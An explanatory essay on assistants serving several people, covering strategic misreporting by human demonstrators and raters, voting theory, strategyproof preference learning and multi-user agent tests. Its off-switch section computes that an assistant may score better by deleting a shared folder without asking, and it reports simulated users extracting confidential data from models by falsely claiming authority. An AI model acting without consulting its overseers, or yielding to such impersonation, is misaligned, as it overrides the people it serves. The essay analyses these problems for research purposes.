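*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to an assistant that serves N people, called principals because the assistant acts on their behalf. Each person h tries to maximise a private reward function R_h. The assistant knows none of these functions and tries to maximise some combination of them, usually the sum R_1 + … + R_N. The players therefore no longer share a payoff.

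In the "bandit apprentice" version, the players choose among a fixed set of options. People first take turns operating the system, and each choice takes effect immediately. The assistant sees which option each person chooses, but not how much that option is worth to them. It then chooses for everyone, aiming to maximize the total payoff.

### A shared curry

Suppose an assistant will cook ten curry dinners for Ana and Ben to share. The dinners will be all mild, all medium or all hot. First, Ana and Ben each cook a batch of curry for their own lunches while the assistant watches. Each person has one of three tastes, and the table shows how much a person with each taste values each meal.

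| | Mild | Medium | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it mild (Ana) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Likes it medium (Ben) | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Likes it hot | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The assistant knows the table and Ana's taste, but not Ben's. If Ben cooks medium curry for his lunches, the assistant concludes that he likes medium. It calculates that a mild dinner is worth 19 to the two of them, a medium one 17 and a hot one 4, so it cooks mild, which is worth 7 to Ben. If he cooks hot curry instead, the assistant concludes that he likes hot. The totals it calculates are then 12 for mild, 16 for medium and 12 for hot, so it cooks medium, which is worth 9 to him. By acting as if his taste were more extreme than it is, Ben gets his favourite dinner, and Ana's payoff falls from 12 to 8.

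But Ben has to eat the hot lunches, which are worth 4 each to him instead of 9. His total depends on how many portions he cooks.

| Portions in Ben's batch | Cooks medium (honest) | Cooks hot (misleading) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 + 70 = 79 | 4 + 90 = 94 |
| 3 | 27 + 70 = 97 | 12 + 90 = 102 |
| 5 | 45 + 70 = 115 | 20 + 90 = 110 |

If he misleads the assistant, he gains 20 over the ten dinners but loses 5 per lunch, so he does better by being honest when the batch has more than four portions.

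A more suspicious assistant doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose it thinks Ben is equally likely to like medium or hot, and knows he would cook hot either way. It then learns nothing from his lunches about which he likes. A medium dinner has the highest expected total, 16.5 compared with 15.5 for mild, so Ben still gets what he wants.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. Their theorem covers rules that pick a winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank the options in any order, then either one voter always decides the outcome or a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their ranking. The theorem doesn't establish how often such opportunities arise or, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026)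 points out, how hard they are to exploit.

People in an assistance game act instead of submitting rankings, so Fickinger and colleagues use Gibbard's more general result, which covers any procedure whose outcome depends on what the players do. They show that it applies when people care little enough about their demonstrations compared with what the assistant does afterwards, so that the demonstrations are effectively votes. Unless one person decides or only two outcomes are possible, somebody's best demonstration will depend on what the others do. Choosing at random helps only a little, because the assistant can do little more than draw lots among rules that let one person decide or allow only two outcomes. An assistance game with one person avoids the problem because the assistant is meant to let that person decide.

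The theorem doesn't rule out honesty when demonstrations matter in their own right, as Ben's five lunches do. It also doesn't apply if people's preferences are restricted in certain ways. In the curry example, each person has one favourite heat and likes a curry less the further it is from that favourite. An assistant that always cooked the milder of the two favourites would give nobody a reason to lie. But with Ana and someone who really likes hot curry, it would cook mild, worth 12 in total, when medium is worth 16.

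*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a later paper with the same main title, shows that it is easy to find a lie that benefits the liar under a common family of learning methods, which match the average of the demonstrations. If an assistant averages two people's thermostat settings and one person chooses 20 degrees, the other can get 24 by choosing 28. In a simulated grid, a program quickly found the equivalent lie for a whole path.

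Fickinger and colleagues compare this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that pranksters taught in less than a day to make racist comments. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences for the writer. That is plausible, though nobody tested it.

### Shared control

Their proposal is to let people operate the system for long enough that misleading choices hurt them. Suppose each person has T turns, after which the assistant makes a single choice. It counts each person's most frequent choice as a vote and picks the option with the most votes. To change their vote, a person has to give up their favourite on at least half their turns. If the favourite is worth at most C and beats the next best option by at least ε, this loses them at least εT/2 and can gain them at most C. Honesty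 is therefore best whenever

T > 2C/ε.

For Ben, 2C/ε is 2 × 9/2 = 9, so ten turns are enough. But if the assistant's choice will apply to ten dinners, he needs more than ninety turns. The guarantee is therefore weak for an assistant that watches people briefly and then acts for years.

Even short demonstrations reduce the incentive to lie about preferences. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a vote among three people over three options, with ties broken at random, where each person's payoffs from the options add up to 1. Suppose the other two have voted for your second and third choices. Voting for your favourite produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while voting for your second choice makes it win. Lying therefore benefits you if your second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of a third of all possible preferences. If voting for an option also means experiencing it once,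 as in a demonstration, and this counts as much as the result, lying benefits you for only a ninth of them.

Even when everyone is honest, however, the assistant may not learn enough to maximise the sum. Suppose Ana cooks mild and her housemate cooks hot. Medium is the best dinner if the housemate's payoffs for mild, medium and hot are 0, 8 and 12, but hot is best if they are 0, 2 and 18. The housemate's favourite is hot in both cases, so the assistant can't identify the best dinner from favourites alone. Fickinger and colleagues prove that an assistant that learns only people's favourites can lose a fixed amount in every later round, even if everyone is honest and never makes mistakes.

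They therefore propose a procedure that reveals each person's whole ranking of the options. A person's choice takes effect only if they haven't chosen that option before, so they work through the options from best to worst. An option gets 1 point for each person who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, 1/3 for each who ranks it third, and so on. Half the time the assistant picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks each option with a probability proportional to its points. Everyone has the same set of points to give, so nobody can do better than to give the most to their favourite. With M options, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(M log M) times the procedure's average total. For Ana and Ben, the procedure averages 14.4 per dinner, compared with 19 for an assistant that knows their tastes.

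### Training on many people's ratings

Developers face the same problem when they train a language model on many people's comparisons of its replies. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make an existing method's result almost worthless. It also uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k raters, any method that never rewards lying may achieve as little as 1/k of the best average payoff. For example, if one of ten raters decides everything, the model may give replies that only that rater likes, when other replies would suit nearly everyone.

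Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians to limit what raters can gain by lying. If three people want the thermostat at 18, 21 and 24 degrees, the third can raise the average to 24 by asking for 33, but the median stays at 21. The method estimates how much each rater values each feature of a reply and takes the median for each feature, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater compares more replies. But they ran no experiments, and their proof assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently. This is rarely true of text, since a reply can't easily become more detailed without becoming longer.

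Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about standard training, which pools everybody's ratings. They prove that it gives each person the same average payoff as answering each question the way a randomly chosen rater would. Each rater has one vote per question, however strongly they feel, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. This is exactly true only if raters always pick the reply they prefer and the training questions resemble those the model will later face.

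By contrast, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes pooled training as a form of Borda count, in which an option scores a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. A rater can then help their favourite by ranking a strong rival last. The two accounts are compatible because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model keeps choosing replies at random, with probabilities that follow the ratings. If developers train it to always give the highest-scoring reply, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

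Following a random rater ignores how much people care, and in the worst case it achieves almost none of the best possible total. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model replies. Still, some of the 2,387 people who rated replies would have been better off if the model had chosen by tossing a coin, whether it followed a random rater or maximised the total.

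Payments can also encourage honesty, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. If Ben had to pay for any loss he caused Ana, his lie would cost him 4 per dinner and gain him 2. Where someone can check the answers later, a platform can reward honesty with influence instead. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives more weight to raters who have been accurate, for instance about traffic on a road. It proves that honesty is then in the raters' interest, and that the total loss over T rounds grows only as √T, whereas with a median it can grow in proportion to T. This method wouldn't work for how hot Ben likes his curry, because no later check could show whether he told the truth.

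### Adding up different people's payoffs

So far we have added Ana's and Ben's payoffs as if one point meant the same to both. We can't check this from their choices. If we multiply all of Ben's payoffs by three, he makes the same choices as before, but a medium dinner is now worth 8 + 27 = 35 in total and a mild one only 12 + 21 = 33. We can't learn the scale from their mistakes either. If a person is noisily rational, doubling all their payoffs and halving the rationality parameter β leaves their behaviour unchanged, so we can't tell a careless person with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences.

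Fickinger and colleagues deal with this by assuming that each person's payoffs add up to the same total. This is a convention, not something the assistant could observe, and it has odd effects. With a total of 20, someone who likes only one dish on the menu gets 20 for it, while someone who likes five dishes equally gets 4 for each.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding payoffs. As Wojtowicz and colleagues explain, he proved that if a group's preferences obey the rules of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

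The main alternatives to the sum can give different answers even when everybody is honest. Here they are for Ana and Ben.

| Rule | Mild | Medium | Hot | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest sum | 19 | 17 | 4 | mild |
| best result for whoever does worst | 7 | 8 | 0 | medium |
| largest product | 84 | 72 | 0 | mild |
| favourite of a random person | – | – | – | mild or medium |

Helping whoever does worst still requires comparisons between people, and it can let one person's small loss outweigh a large gain for everyone else. A softer version maximises the sum but guarantees everyone a minimum. If the minimum were 8, Ana and Ben would get medium. Maximising the product of their payoffs, which the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining, needs no common scale, since tripling Ben's payoffs triples the product for every option and leaves their ranking unchanged. But it needs a fallback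 that counts as zero, such as going without dinner. Choosing a random person's favourite requires no comparison between people.

Majority voting may not produce a winner. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses the classic case, in which three people rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Somebody has to choose among these rules, and that choice affects who benefits. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) treats the authority to choose a rule as separate from the ability to apply it. A language model that can calculate every row of the table may still lack the authority to decide which row to use.

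### Opposite instructions

In the off-switch game, an assistant waits for the person's decision because it is evidence about the payoff the assistant is trying to maximise. With two people, each decision is evidence about only part of that payoff. If deleting a shared folder is worth 10 to Ana and −4 to Ben, she says "go ahead" and he says "stop". An assistant that maximises the sum of their payoffs deletes the folder, even though Ben is not mistaken about what he wants.

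Suppose the deletion is worth 10 to each of the two people with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, independently. Acting without asking is worth 8.8 in total. If either person can veto the deletion, waiting is worth only 0.36 × 20 = 7.2, so the assistant does better by not asking. If one approval is enough, waiting is worth 10.08. But if an unwanted deletion were worth −30, one person's loss would outweigh the other's gain, and the veto would be the best of the three options.

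The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply here because there are only two outcomes: the assistant proceeds or stops. Under either voting rule, neither Ana nor Ben can gain by lying. The incentive to lie returns if the assistant also considers how strongly they object, because Ben then has a reason to claim that every file is vital.

Organisations often settle such conflicts by rank. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 26 language models could do the same. The models received instructions from several simulated colleagues and had to follow the more senior person when those instructions conflicted. Nearly all did worse on tasks with conflicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 per cent of tasks carried out correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent.

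Ranking people removes the most senior person's reason to misstate their preferences, but it gives everyone else a reason to lie about who they are. In another test, simulated users tried to get confidential information, sometimes by falsely claiming authorisation. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting it fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. Yang and colleagues don't recommend a fixed ranking for real use. They argue that authority should come from explicit rules about matters such as ownership and consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

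Before an assistant can defer to several people, someone has to decide who is entitled to give which instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. An assistant can't work out who has legitimate authority just by learning what each person wants, because intruders have preferences just as owners do.
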